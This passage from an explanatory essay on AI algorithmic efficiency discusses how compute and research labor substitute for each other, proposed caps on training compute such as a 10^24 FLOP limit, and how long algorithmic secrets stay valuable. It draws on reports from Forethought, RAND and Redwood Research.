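Another commenter objected to the simple formula from the opposite side. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while human research labor has grown by only three or four. The commenter argued that if the two were poor substitutes, the shortage of labor should be crippling by now. Davidson found this persuasive against the version of the formula that uses total compute, but less so against the version that uses the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number hasn't grown dramatically.

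Which side of the dispute is right depends on how well researchers can predict the behavior of large models from small ones. Only advances whose effects are unpredictable, or don't appear in small models, require experiments near the frontier. A freeze in compute would limit the discovery of those advances as well as their use.

Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that efficiency rises by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. Ho guessed about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude in a year. Both figures are personal judgments that do not follow from the formulas.

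### Limits on training compute

A legal cap on training compute weakens if better algorithms let developers train more capable models under it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal that Forethought discusses, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict algorithmic research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

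A cap of 10^24 FLOP would then allow as much after five years as 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP allows with today's methods. With the 13-month doubling time that Forethought gives for fixed compute, that figure would be only about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a cap would be more effective than its supporters thought, so the case for banning research is weaker.

That conclusion depends on which past gains would continue under a cap. The 13-month figure comes from models a million times smaller than the cap allows and covers only pretraining loss. If developers could sustain Ho's 10x yearly gain through better data and reinforcement learning, the same cap would allow the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP after five years. Advances that help less at larger scales would also keep their value under a cap, because developers would never reach the scale at which they stop working.

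A cap on compute could also slow discovery. Gundlach and colleagues warn that when compute is limited, researchers might never learn what some methods can do at scale.

*AI 2040* proposes letting training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought thinks this combination would be hard to maintain. If nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would clearly outperform an LSTM in a large enough run. The fitted exponents imply that a millionfold increase in compute would widen the gap about 200-fold, if the curves held that far. Researchers would need less skill to notice the better method, though someone would still have to try it.

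### How long a secret is worth protecting

AI companies also have to decide which methods to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes an insight's shelf life among the properties that bear on this decision. A secret loses its value when a better method replaces it or when someone else discovers it independently. Some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years.

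How long an algorithmic insight stays useful matters because protecting it can be burdensome. RAND describes five levels of security for such insights. The lower levels are mostly good industry practice, but the highest can require shielded, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would make research harder. An idea's value is also a poor guide to how easily a company can protect it. For example, the Transformer's attention mechanism is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

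If everyone's efficiency grows 3x a year, a private method that improves efficiency 1.2x gives a company a lead of roughly two months, and one that improves it 2x gives a lead of roughly seven and a half months. The company would lose little by revealing the smaller improvement. But if the gain grows with compute, the lead gets longer with each larger model until rivals find the same method.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stolen methods with stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief can use weights immediately, while a method can improve one generation of models after another. But a method is worth little to someone who lacks the compute, data and engineers to use it. Because a method's benefit can also depend on the scale of training, the same method can be worth several times as much to a large developer as to a small one.

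The Chinchilla correction was once such a secret. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about it before DeepMind published it, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck and Anders, 2026), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Because the correction's value grows with compute, stealing it would have helped a rival with a frontier-sized budget a lot, but one with a small budget hardly at all.

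Buck and Anders estimate that access to one company's private information is about as useful for AI safety as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They rank algorithms and architectures as the least important kind of inside knowledge, partly because openly released models aren't far behind closed ones. They acknowledge that this evidence is imperfect, because developers probably trained those open models partly by distillation, which can hide a larger gap in algorithms.

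According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI kept o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, secret for about ten months. DeepSeek came close to matching it within months of its release. Releasing a product can therefore lead competitors to a secret method without any theft, because they can see what is possible and look for a way to do it.

The lag could matter more if AI systems speed up research. If efficiency triples each year, a 2.5-month lead is about a 1.26-fold advantage. If progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would be about a tenfold advantage. Buck and Anders also expect a company that is far ahead to feel less pressure to release its models, which would remove one of the main ways outsiders learn what it has found.
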